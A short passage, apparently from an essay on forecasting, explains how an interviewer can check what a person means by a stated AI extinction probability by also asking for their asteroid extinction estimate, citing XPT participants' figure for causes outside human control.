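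An interviewer can resolve some of this by asking what would happen, by when and under what assumptions, and then asking for the person's estimate of extinction from an asteroid strike by 2100. XPT participants put extinction from all causes outside human control at about 0.004%, so someone who says 15% for AI and 5% for asteroids is using 5% to mean "unlikely". If they say 1 in a million for asteroids instead, they can clearly express very small risks, and they probably mean the 15%.
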